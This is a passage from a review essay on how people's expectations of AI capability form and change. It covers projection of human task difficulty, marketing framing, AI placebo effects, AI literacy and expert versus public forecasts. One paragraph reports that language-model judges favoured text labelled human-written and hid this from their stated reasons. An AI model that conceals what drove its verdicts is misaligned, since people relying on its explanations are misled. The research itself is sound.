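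Both groups judged the same chatbot, so a difference in accuracy can't explain why their confidence differed. Users rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful, but a parent who had seen only five exchanges couldn't know that. After reading an answer about baby food, that parent could reasonably suspect that the chatbot didn't understand questions well.

### When people had to pay

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex.

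They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what the chance was worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids were slightly lower after errors on easy diagrams (an average of $0.23) than after errors on hard ones ($0.25), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

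This doesn't show that the effect is zero. Even going from one error to five lowered bids by only six cents, and the results don't rule out a penalty for easy errors as large as the effect of two extra errors. Participants also rated AI in general before and after the task, on statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". These ratings shifted slightly but significantly in the expected direction (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones, while those who did so more often showed no significant difference.

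Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing *alignment* from *clarity*. A system's pattern of abilities is aligned if it matches what users expected, and clear if users can tell with confidence what the system can and cannot do. Alignment makes clarity easier to reach, because people need fewer examples when a system behaves as they expected. But people can also learn an unfamiliar pattern if it is easy to notice or they have enough experience with it. In the diagram experiment, the errors fell at one end of the range and the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, so both patterns were probably easy to see. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing this with errors that are random or depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect a lack of clarity to reduce reliance more than a lack of alignment does.

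### What could reconcile the results

Projection may change what people say about AI more than what they do with it. This fits the diagram experiment, where ratings shifted but bids did not. But Dreyfuss and Raux also found effects on behaviour, including whom participants gave problems to and which link parents chose, so this can't be the whole explanation.

A more promising difference is how much of the record participants saw. In the earlier example of the strong and weak solvers, suppose the observer sees the solver attempt one easy and one hard problem and get only one right. The chance that the solver is strong is then 37.5%, whichever problem it was. Failing the easy problem is stronger evidence of a weak solver than failing the hard one, but here it comes with a success on the hard problem, which offsets the difference. In the simplest version of item response theory, the estimate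 of ability from any fixed set of problems depends only on the number of right answers.

Participants in the diagram experiment saw all ten results, so those who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on the complex ones. Their average bids might therefore not change even if they fully projected human difficulty onto the tool. In the mathematics experiment, people saw only one result, so no other result could offset it. In the parenting experiment, both groups saw the same three useful answers, so nothing offset the stranger mistakes.

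The tasks also differed. Most people failed the hard mathematics problems, but almost anyone can draw a diagram with seven boxes, even if it takes longer than drawing one with three. Bidders also had to write their own prompts, so a low bid could reflect doubts about their skill at prompting as well as about the tool.

The clarity of the pattern alone doesn't explain the difference. The delegation experiment made the pattern clear by marking easy problems in blue and hard ones in green, yet a third of the participants with Morgan still used the AI for everything. However, these participants had to notice a gap of only 12 points between the AI and people on easy problems, whereas the errors on diagrams were obvious.

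There is fairly strong evidence that how hard humans find a task affects what people initially expect of AI and what they infer from a single result. It is less clear how much this affects their behaviour once they have seen an AI succeed and fail on a range of tasks.

Projection gives someone who knows little about an AI a starting point, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not call it an error. Learning about each kind of task separately could take a long time. Projection works better the more closely the AI's difficulties follow human ones. In *On the Perception of Difficulty*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) had already made a small comparison between people and an image classifier, and found that the classifier was unsure about some pictures that people found fairly easy.

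### Where the models of late 2026 are still uneven

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and school mathematics is no longer a good place to look for surprising failures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 short tasks that require no expertise, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks came in groups of four similar versions. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt.

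The models were less reliable when they had to be right every time. The researchers estimated how often each model would solve all four versions of a task on every one of four attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon reached 80.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 73.7%. But each of the 18 models got at least one answer right in 98.5% or more of the groups of four versions, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

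People working without tools got 90.8% of the original versions right, so the best models did no worse overall. But across 19 kinds of task, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). Someone who expected these models to struggle where people do would therefore tend to be wrong. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers.

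These figures exaggerate how uneven the models are in everyday use. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of a group of mostly older models had failed, and where failure would look absurd to a person. The correlation also compares people and models on overlapping but different sets of tasks.

The gap was much larger on another visual test. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Coding agents that could write their own image-analysis programs scored 24.7% to 50.6%. Newer versions have replaced both models since the test came out in July 2026, so the gap may have narrowed.

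AI's abilities are also uneven in expert work, where outsiders have little idea what is hard even for people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents contribute to the company's own AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Physical work is further behind. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

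Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, argue for measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses, partly to make models easier to use. A profile by type of task would help someone who expects AI to find hard what humans find hard, but it couldn't predict every failure. In the tests by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, a model that failed one version of a task was only slightly more likely to fail the others. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake on a group of four versions, it usually answered the other three correctly on every attempt. This pattern is neither aligned nor clear in Anthis and colleagues' sense. The mistakes are also easy to overlook, because about 40% of the failures were near misses, such as a count that was off by one.

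## Do descriptions and marketing still colour judgement after people have used the system?

Most people hear about an AI system before they use it, from an advertisement, a benchmark score or a colleague. What they are told is called *framing*. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, set out two theories of how framing might still affect people's judgement after they have used a system. Under *assimilation*, the effect mentioned earlier, a description that promises a lot raises people's ratings. Under *contrast*, people judge a system by the difference between what they expected and what they got, so the same description lowers their ratings.

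A simple formula covers both. Let q be the rating that users would give a system if they had heard nothing about it, and e the rating they expected to give. Their rating after use is then

r = q + w(e − q).

If w is zero, the promise has no lasting effect. A positive w means assimilation and a negative w means contrast. Suppose q is 5 out of 7 and an advertisement leads a buyer to expect 6.5. She rates the system 5.6 if w is 0.4 and 4.4 if w is −0.4.

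Her rating falls below 6.5 in both cases, so researchers can't tell from disappointment alone which theory is right. They have to compare people who used the same system after hearing different things about it. Since q is then the same for everyone, w is the gap between the groups' ratings after use divided by the gap before use.

### An experiment with mislabelled models

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports an experiment of this kind with 162 American online workers. Each used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 or one of three Claude models of increasing strength. Beforehand, they read a page introducing the weakest, middle or strongest model from the same family, regardless of which one they were about to use. The page gave the model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. Each of the 18 combinations of model used and model described had nine participants.

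This produced three groups of 54:

| Group | Model described | Model used | Perceived intelligence before use (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversold | Strongest (two thirds) or middle | Weakest (two thirds) or middle | 5.46 |
| Matched | Each tier equally often | Same as described | 5.33 |
| Undersold | Weakest (two thirds) or middle | Strongest (two thirds) or middle | 4.79 |

Participants worked with their model on three tasks, always in the same order. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny acronyms. Before and after the session, they rated the model's intelligence, usefulness and ease of use, with the last two combined into one measure.

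Chance probably explains why the table shows underselling lowering expectations more than overselling raises them. Before use, participants knew only what they had read, and the matched group had read the same mix of descriptions as the other two groups combined. Its average should therefore lie halfway between theirs, at about 5.13.

The evidence for a difference between the oversold and undersold groups is much stronger (p = 0.0009). The gap in usefulness was smaller, 4.21 against 3.96 on a five-point scale, and its p-value of 0.029 would not be significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons the researchers made before participants used the system. They did not correct any of their p-values and argued that the agreement between the two measures made up for this, but the same people filled in both, so the two results are not independent.

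The paper also contradicts itself about the order of the study. According to its introduction, participants read the description before the first survey. According to its account of the procedure, they took the survey first, in which case the description could not have affected their answers. The size of the intelligence gap makes it more likely that they read the description first.

After the session, oversold participants lowered their ratings and undersold participants raised them. The further the description was from the truth, the more the ratings changed. According to the paper, the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. That would be assimilation, and especially striking because the oversold group had used weaker models. But the paper gives no average ratings after use for each group and no test of whether the remaining gap exceeded chance, so we cannot calculate w. The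 tasks also took as little as five minutes each. The gap might disappear within a week of regular use, although Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier work in which expectations still affected ratings of a service after weeks.

### Did the descriptions change the work?

GPT-5 scored the participants' finished work against a list of criteria, with no information about which model they had used or read about. Each step up in the real model's tier raised quality by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step in the description from undersold to oversold raised it by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. On the picture task, even the real tier made no difference, because the same image generator drew every picture.

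So quality varied with the real model, as far as the experiment could detect. The estimate for framing is imprecise (95% confidence interval roughly −0.11 to 0.38), and the results don't rule out an effect almost as large as that of a real difference in tier.

The groups also prompted differently, mostly on the acronym task. Oversold participants sent more and shorter messages and gave more bare commands, such as "Try again". Undersold participants more often built on the model's replies, for example by naming a favourite acronym and asking for others like it. Oversold participants also submitted acronyms that were closer to the model's wording, with a similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for undersold participants.

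The researchers attribute these differences to framing, but the models participants actually used may be responsible. No oversold participant had the strongest model and no undersold participant had the weakest, and the comparisons of prompting style do not adjust for this. Someone whose model keeps producing bad jokes has good reason to type "Try again", however the model was described. And because the acronym task always came last, the experiment can't show whether the differences grew with time or depended on how open-ended the task was.

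### What changed people's minds about the model

The researchers then looked for what went along with a change in someone's ratings. They tested the quality of the finished work, the change in the person's confidence about doing the tasks with the model, and whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded expectations:

| | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
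| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Change in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A coefficient of 0.47 means that people who were one standard deviation higher on that measure changed their rating by 0.47 standard deviations more on average. All the coefficients were statistically significant (p < 0.001) except the two for quality. Because the researchers tested one predictor at a time, the coefficients are also correlations, and the largest accounts for only a quarter of the variation in how ratings changed.

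The researchers conclude from this that people are "still rating the pitch, not the product". But whether a model met expectations is also an opinion. A participant might say that the model exceeded her expectations, that she did well and that the model is intelligent, all because she enjoyed the session. The researchers reply that the questions used different scales at different times, and that confidence concerns the user's ability rather than the model's. Those differences make the answers less likely to overlap, but a good mood or a tendency to rate generously could still raise all three.

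The lack of a link between users' ratings and quality is also weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5's quality scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better. If the measure is this noisy, it will correlate weakly with users' ratings even if users notice good work. Each participant also used only one model, so they had nothing to compare it with, and the model's real tier explained only about 7% of the variation in quality.

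The researchers warn organisations that overselling a tool may reduce satisfaction later. Participants who were oversold a tool lowered their ratings, but if a gap remained, they still rated weaker models higher than undersold participants rated stronger ones. That might give an employer who only wanted good reviews a reason to oversell.

### AI support that did nothing

Earlier experiments told people they were using an AI when there was none, much as a medical trial gives some patients a sugar pill. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked people to unscramble words. They told some participants that an AI system would adjust the difficulty to their errors, and others that it would read their stress from a webcam, but nothing adjusted the puzzles.

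The first experiment had 255 participants after exclusions. Those who believed the system responded to their errors expected to do better than people without support, and still rated their performance higher afterwards. The webcam story had no reliable effect on expectations or later ratings. The groups did not differ significantly in how many puzzles they solved.

The webcam story did work in a second experiment, in which 75 people each solved puzzles both with and without the supposed AI. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 of 40 puzzles with it and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24 either way, so their forecast was accurate with the AI and too low without it. Ratings fell after the puzzles in both conditions, but participants still thought they had done better with the AI. The researchers found no sign that the gap had narrowed, which puts w close to 1.

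Participants could not see how they would have done on the same puzzles without the AI, so they had little evidence to correct their expectations. Kosch and colleagues suggest that people also notice evidence more when it confirms what they expect. For example, an easy puzzle that happens to follow a mistake looks like help from the system.

A warning may not be enough to remove the effect. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), participants performed better with a sham AI and rated it positively even after reading a negative description of it. The paper presents this as evidence that they weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants may still have guessed that researchers who build an AI system hope it will help. But the result also suggests that everything else people have heard about AI can weaken the effect of a single description.

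A recent experiment found no lasting effect. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) studied *AI washing*, the practice of exaggerating the AI in a product. They had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse and told them that in some rounds AI would smooth their movements or respond to signals from their body. To make this believable, the researchers staged a connection error and had students rest a hand on a fake sensor. The students expected to do better with AI, but their speed, their accuracy and the ratings they gave afterwards for workload and usability did not differ significantly between rounds.

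Anyone using a mouse can see at once whether the pointer has hit the target, which may explain why the effect of the promise faded. But a small effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 28. The questions also differed, which may matter because Kosch and colleagues found a lasting effect on how well people thought they had done but none on workload.

Even a description meant to be favourable can lower ratings. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) gave 365 people a choice between a large language model and a smaller one. Information about energy use made them far more likely to choose the smaller model, but those who chose this "eco-friendly" option reported lower quality and satisfaction. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. Participants picked the model themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

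### When a modest promise worked better

Khadpe and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They told people that a travel-planning chatbot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive. Participants then used it to choose a hotel and flights for a trip from Montreal. The "chatbot" was really a customer-support worker who did not know which description the participant had read. The first study had 140 participants, some of whom read no description. On five-point scales, the others gave these average ratings:

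| Description | Usability expected | Usability after use | Willingness to keep using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High competence (professional, executive) | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 |
| Low competence (toddler, teenager) | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 |

The group that expected less started 0.69 points below the other group and ended 0.44 points above it, so w is about −0.6, a clear contrast effect. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this partly to people forgiving fewer mistakes in a system that sounds competent. But even the group that expected more found the chatbot more usable than they had expected, so promising less seems to have raised ratings by making the pleasant surprise bigger.

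A second study compared descriptions of the chatbot at five levels of competence, with about 20 people per description. Willingness to keep using the chatbot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 as a young student and 3.35 as a trained professional. The only significant differences involved the toddler description, so describing a chatbot as less competent may help only when the description is absurdly low.

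However, low-competence descriptions made people less interested in trying the chatbot. Among 80 other people who only read the descriptions, interest averaged 2.95 for high competence and 1.50 for low. A company that compared its chatbot to a toddler might therefore please its customers but attract very few.

Describing a chatbot as warm had no such drawback. People were more interested in trying a chatbot described as warm, and after using it they were more willing to cooperate with it (4.23 against 3.85 for one described as cold). Khadpe and colleagues see this as only partial support for assimilation, because ratings of the chatbot's warmth after use did not differ significantly.

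### Language models as judges

Framing can also affect the judgements of language models. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with a total sample of 1,260, that used short statements to raise or lower expectations of a suggestion. Both people and models rated suggestions of equal quality more favourably when expectations were higher, which is assimilation. Judgements were more distorted when expectations were further from actual quality. The formula predicts this even if w stays the same, because the distortion is w multiplied by the difference between expected and actual quality.

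The researchers report that people tended to adjust their ratings unconsciously, while models adjusted theirs in a consistent and traceable way. But the models' explanations may not reveal the adjustment. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models preferred text labelled as human-written to text labelled as a language model's, and almost never mentioned the label when explaining their verdicts. Someone could detect this bias by swapping the labels and comparing the verdicts, but not by reading the explanations. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that people also trusted the same text more when its label named a human author.

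### Why a promise sometimes backfires

Whether expectations shift people's judgement towards what they were promised (assimilation) or away from it (contrast) may depend on how obvious the difference is between promise and performance. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people saw positive, neutral or negative ratings of a video game before playing it. Positive ratings led players to rate a game higher if it lived up to them, but lower if it was clearly unenjoyable.

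Several of the AI experiments fit this explanation. Ratings stayed closer to the promise in experiments where the promise was hard to check. It is hard to tell whether an assistant that supposedly reads stress from a webcam has made a word puzzle easier, or whether a chatbot is GPT-4 or GPT-5 without trying both. A "toddler" who can compare hotel packages, however, is an obvious surprise. The mouse fits less well, because its performance was easy to see but ratings showed neither pattern. The error story in Kosch and colleagues' first experiment is also a poor fit. Participants could have checked whether the puzzles got easier after mistakes, yet they still rated their performance higher than people without support did. The webcam story in the same experiment was harder to check, but it had not reliably raised expectations, so comparing the two stories can't test the explanation, which remains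 a conjecture.

A description may also change the experience itself. In *Influencing human-AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, participants read that a chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or none. Those who saw it as caring rated the same chatbot as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Scientific American reports that the effect appeared with the more complex of two chatbots but not with the simpler one. A chatbot that adapts to what people write may respond more warmly to someone who expects warmth and writes accordingly. If so, q differs between users, and part of the difference in ratings reflects a real difference in the conversations. Khadpe and colleagues found no significant differences in the kinds of words people used with their travel chatbot, but the people operating it had been told to stay emotionally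 neutral.

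## Do experience with AI and knowledge of AI make expectations more accurate?

Using AI often, knowing how it works and feeling positive about it are different things, and none of them guarantees accurate expectations. Still, someone who uses AI every day or knows how it works should be less reliant on what advertisements promise.

### People who know less about AI are often keener to use it

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 301 online respondents whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, and 64% thought so. They also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all chose those who knew more about AI.

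The researchers then measured AI literacy with multiple-choice tests, instead of asking people to rate their own knowledge. They compared the scores with *receptivity*, their term for people's inclination to use AI. These are the correlations, calculated from the test statistics in the paper:

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.23 |
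| 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online respondents | General attitudes to AI products | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks | −0.19 |

People who scored lower were more receptive in every group, though the link was weak. Even a correlation of −0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in receptivity.

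Tully and colleagues attribute the link to a sense of magic. If an AI system can predict how funny a joke is, someone who knows little about AI may think it has a sense of humour and feel awe. Someone who knows more will recognise that the system can do this by matching patterns, and will be less impressed. Low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this agreement statistically accounted for part of their greater receptivity. But the researchers measured everything in one survey, so they can't tell whether the awe made people receptive or the other way round.

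Their last study tested the explanation more directly. Half of its 1,006 participants considered tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion column. The other half considered related tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. Low scorers were keener than high scorers to give AI the tasks that seem to need human qualities, but less keen to give it the others.

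High scorers also distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of task. On a seven-point scale, the ratings of people one standard deviation above the average test score differed by about 1.7 points between the two kinds, compared with 0.6 points for people one standard deviation below it. Greater knowledge may therefore help people form separate expectations for separate tasks. Careless answers could produce the same pattern, since someone who clicks at random will fail the test and rate all tasks alike. The researchers screened participants with two attention checks, which makes this less likely.

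Wanting to use AI is also different from thinking it works well. The 1,000 online respondents rated whether AI was capable of seven tasks, including composing a song and piloting a plane. Low scorers rated it slightly less capable, with a gap of about 0.3 points out of seven between people one standard deviation below average and people one above. They also feared its effect on humanity more, but were slightly more receptive to using it. Tully and colleagues did not measure how well AI performed these tasks, so it's unclear whose ratings were more accurate. AI could already write news articles and recommend music, which supports the high scorers' ratings on those tasks, but respondents were not asked how well or how reliably it could do them.

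*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data on the 401 online workers and found that the result depended on the kind of tool. For image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps, workers who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had 31% lower odds of more frequent use. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the odds were only 9% lower, and the difference was not statistically significant. With the original researchers' control variables, the odds were 39% lower for the first group of tools and 25% lower for writing assistants, and both differences were statistically significant.

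For each of the four less familiar kinds of tool, between 65% and 78% of the workers had never used it, so the link for those tools mostly reflects who had tried them at all. Inouzhe Valdes concludes that low scorers try a wider range of AI products, which is narrower than the claim that they are more receptive to AI in general. The reanalysis covers only one of the seven studies and relies on workers' own reports of their use. But it provides no evidence that people who use AI more also know more about it.

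There is some evidence that learning about AI makes people more selective about when they rely on it. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), Chiang and Yin found that people who received AI literacy training relied on a model when it performed well and held back when its output was uncertain or flawed. The paper also cites research in which people with higher AI literacy trusted medical AI less, while those with higher digital literacy trusted it more. If knowledge makes people selective, it could raise their trust in one system and lower it in another.

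### Overestimating one's work with AI

To delegate well, people also need to judge how well they do with AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants with access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) had to send it at least one message about each problem. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many problems they had solved:

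| | Participants | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 12.98 | 16.50 | 3.52 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT | 245 | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Study 2, without AI | 207 | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

People who used ChatGPT scored well above those who didn't, but slightly below ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65. The users also overestimated their own scores considerably, even in the second study, where the researchers offered a £0.50 bonus for an accurate estimate. But ChatGPT does not seem to be the cause, because people without it overestimated just as much.

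What may change with AI is who overestimates most. Under the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, people who do badly at a task overestimate themselves more than people who do well. Fernandes and colleagues modelled a person's true share of right answers as Φ(θ), where θ is their skill and Φ converts any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. The share that the person thinks they got right is

Φ((θ + b) / σ).

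Here b is a bias shared by the whole group, and σ is higher the less people know about their own skill. If σ is 1, people's estimates differ from their true scores only by the shared bias. If σ is larger, estimates bunch towards the middle, so the weakest participants overestimate the most. Without AI, σ was 1.78 in an earlier study of 3,543 people and 1.53 in the second study. With ChatGPT, it was 1.01 and 1.13.

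The researchers conclude that AI use removed the Dunning–Kruger effect, although the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small one. Scores varied less among participants with ChatGPT than among those without it, possibly because most of them could copy similar answers from the same model. This smaller variation may explain why the researchers found little or no effect.

AI literacy did not make people's estimates of their own scores more accurate. Participants who reported more technical understanding of AI did no better on the problems but overestimated their scores slightly more, with correlations of 0.21 and 0.20 in the two studies. Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with AI.

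A simpler explanation is that participants rated their own literacy, and did so after solving the problems. People who overrate themselves will probably overrate both their literacy and their performance, and anyone who thinks the session went well may feel more expert. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gives another reason to distrust such ratings. When students used a language model for a science task, their ratings of their own AI skills predicted neither how they managed their use of the model nor how well they did. Fernandes and colleagues' result is therefore about people who *think* they understand AI. The correlations also account for only about 4% of the variation.

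Participants in the first study also estimated how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve by itself. Their average estimate rose from 16.5 before the session to 17.7 after it, further from the true figure of 13.65. The spread of answers suggests that a few people entered impossible numbers above 20, which would inflate both averages. But estimates also rose in groups with no sign of such errors, such as from 16.3 to 18.0 among participants who scored 16. Participants had just used ChatGPT on 20 problems, but they hadn't learned which answers were right, so they had little to correct their expectations with.

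Overconfidence can also make people use AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on logical reasoning with 249 participants, found that those who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI system's advice. People who overrate what they can do alone will see little reason to accept help. The problem is different when they overrate what they and the AI achieve together, because they will then see little reason to check the result.

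### Beliefs that have gone out of date

People who once judged AI's abilities correctly will also underestimate it if it improves and their expectations stay the same.

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, described a growing gap in people's understanding of what AI could do. Many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by its blunders. Others paid for the latest models and used them professionally for programming, mathematics and research, where Karpathy thought recent progress had been staggering. The Decoder reports that Karpathy saw the two groups as talking past each other. ChatGPT's voice mode could fail at very simple questions while OpenAI's best coding agent spent an hour successfully restructuring a large program.

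Karpathy's account gives two separate causes. People use old or free models, and models have improved much more at some tasks than at others. Developers can automatically check whether a program works and train a model on the result, but it's harder to score an essay or a piece of advice. Companies also earn more from programming tools. So someone who pays for the best model but only asks it for advice may notice little improvement. She could have accurate expectations of its advice but expect far too little of its programming.

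Heavy users could make the opposite mistake and expect too much, since people who trust an assistant on one task tend to trust it on unrelated ones. A programmer who watches an agent finish days of work in an hour might overestimate how well it can answer a legal question.

Many people don't know that they are using an old model. Willison (2026), commenting on Karpathy's post, noted that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much weaker model from the GPT-4o era, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. People can easily assume that the AI they can speak to is the most advanced one, so someone could use voice mode every day and still judge AI by what it could do two years earlier.

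Even people who used the best models in April 2026 would need to update their beliefs by the end of the year. In April, The Decoder named GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 as examples of the latest models. By November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked two newer models from the same companies, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of Google's latest release (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

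Karpathy did not measure anyone's beliefs to support his explanation, but earlier evidence makes it plausible that first impressions last. The voice assistant users Luger and Sellen interviewed mostly gave up on key tasks after a few failures and kept to simple requests, from which they could not tell whether the assistant had improved. To test Karpathy's explanation properly, researchers would have to ask people which model they last used and when, have them predict how well current models would do on specific tasks, and then run the models on those tasks.

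Existing surveys are a much weaker test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. In India, China, Nigeria and two Gulf states, more than 80% of employees said they regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it regularly and 40% to 48% trusted it. These figures don't measure how accurate people's expectations are. Using AI may build trust, but people may also use it more because they already trust it.

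### Hopes, fears and forecasts

Most of the surveys that Stanford HAI draws on ask how people feel about AI or how they think it will affect society, rather than what they think it can do now. In 2025, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries and found that 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, while 52% said such products made them nervous. Neither result measures how accurately people predict what AI can do, such as how well a chatbot translates a letter.

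Tully and colleagues compared 27 countries and found that people were more receptive to AI in countries with less AI expertise. They measured receptivity by averaging agreement with four Ipsos statements: that AI will profoundly change people's lives within three to five years, that AI products make life easier, that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks, and that companies using AI can be trusted. A person could expect enormous change because she thinks AI is very capable, and distrust the companies for the same reason. Averaging her answers can make it harder to see how capable she thinks AI is.

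The gap between AI experts and the public is also mainly about the future. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts. As Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?* explains, Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at AI-related conferences. It asked both groups whether AI would have a positive effect over the next 20 years:

| Area | Experts | Public |
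|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

These answers combine a forecast with a judgement about what would be good, so two people can expect the same change and disagree about whether to welcome it. Experts and the public largely agreed, for example, that AI would lead to fewer jobs for cashiers, journalists and software engineers. The experts have also chosen to work on AI and may benefit from its success, so their optimism is not evidence that they are right.

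In a University College London survey cited by Communications of the ACM, AI researchers assumed that the public lacks trust in AI because of low AI literacy. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute disagrees, arguing that people hold nuanced views that don't depend on technical knowledge. Tully and colleagues' results partly support both views, since people who knew less about AI were more fearful of it but also more willing to use it.

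Forecasts with a definite outcome are a better test of expertise, because researchers can eventually score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collected such predictions from experts and the public. According to Stanford HAI, the two groups agreed on only 9% of the forecasts about AI's capabilities, and where they differed, the public usually expected slower progress. For 2030, the experts' median forecast of accuracy on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, was 25 points higher than the public's. They also expected AI to assist 18% of American work hours by then, compared with the public's 10%. (Stanford HAI's summary gives the experts' figure as 80%, but its detailed results show 18%.)

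On one question, the public's forecast has turned out to be closer to the truth than the experts'. The public gave a higher probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. OpenAI's agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

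The *Brier score*, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. AI did solve such a problem, so the outcome here is 1. A forecast of 20% would score 0.64, and a forecast of 10% would score 0.81. The public therefore did better on this question, whatever the exact probabilities were.

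One question can't show which group is better at forecasting. The public may have been right partly because it didn't realize how hard these problems were, especially as it expected less of AI on FrontierMath than the experts did. Most of the other forecasts that Stanford HAI reports are for 2030 or 2040.

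## What does domain knowledge change in how people judge AI?

The people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT never learned which of its answers were wrong. Someone who knows the subject can check an AI's answers themselves, which gives them feedback that other users lack.

### When people cannot check an answer

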